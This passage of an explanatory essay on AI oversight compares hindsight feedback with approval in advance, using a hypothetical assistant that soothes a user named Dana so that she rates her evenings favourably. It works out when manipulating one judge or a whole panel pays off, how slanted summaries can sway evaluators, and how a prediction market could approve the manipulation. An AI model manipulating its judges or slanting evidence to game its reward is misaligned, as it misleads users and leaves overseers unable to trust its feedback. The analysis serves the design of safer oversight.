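A three-month wait removes the incentive in the middle column but has no effect in the last. Dana must also have no contact with the assistant during the wait, because it could otherwise repeat the soothing just before the question.

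Liang and colleagues' mathematics assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, so hindsight can correct only their beliefs about what happened. If Dana's general standard has changed, Dana can review every evening in perfect detail and still sincerely call each one well spent.

Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback because evaluating a system by outcomes encourages tricks that take several steps, as in the loan task. Hindsight feedback and approval in advance protect against different failures. Hindsight is useful when the system can't alter the outcome, such as the resolution of a television. When the outcome is itself a verdict, giving the system credit for it recreates the incentive to manipulate that verdict, and approval in advance looks safer.

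### Asking someone else

A designer could also get the verdict from people the system has not been able to soothe. Suppose Dana and four other people judge Dana's evenings by majority vote, and each would independently say "mistake" with a probability of 0.8. Soothing Dana alone matters only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 15% of the time, so it changes the outcome with a probability of about 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. That is worth 0.74 points, less than the 1 point the system gives up to soothe Dana.

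This protection depends on the assistant having no contact with the other judges. If it can soothe all five by giving up 1 point for each, the chance of a majority for "mistake" falls from 0.94 to 0.06. The assistant then gains about 7.1 points and gives up 5, so it again has an incentive to soothe. Reaching all the judges through one widely read article about the value of rest would take even fewer points.

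Judges who have never dealt with the assistant may still depend on it for their evidence. Liang and colleagues point out that a system's output can influence a separate evaluator, whose beliefs also come from the interaction. The assistant could slant its summary of Dana's month for a panel, as with the loan summaries. To avoid this, the panel would need the record itself, but the record doesn't show how tired Dana was or how much the novel still mattered.

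The larger problem is that the panel's verdict isn't Dana's. Strangers can agree that 25 evenings of television are too many and be wrong about Dana. It seems more promising to let Dana judge the evenings and have the outsiders oversee the assistant, approving its steps in advance. Their standards would not have shifted along with Dana's, and they would need to know much less about Dana's life to judge whether a week of reassurance is a fair way to prepare someone for a question.

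The wording of the outsiders' task would matter. Farquhar and colleagues consider handing approval to a prediction market, where traders bet on how well an action will turn out. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, foresee a high reward and bid the price up without telling anyone about the problem. Outsiders asked to predict how satisfied Dana will be at the end of the month would likewise approve the soothing, because they would correctly expect it to leave her satisfied.
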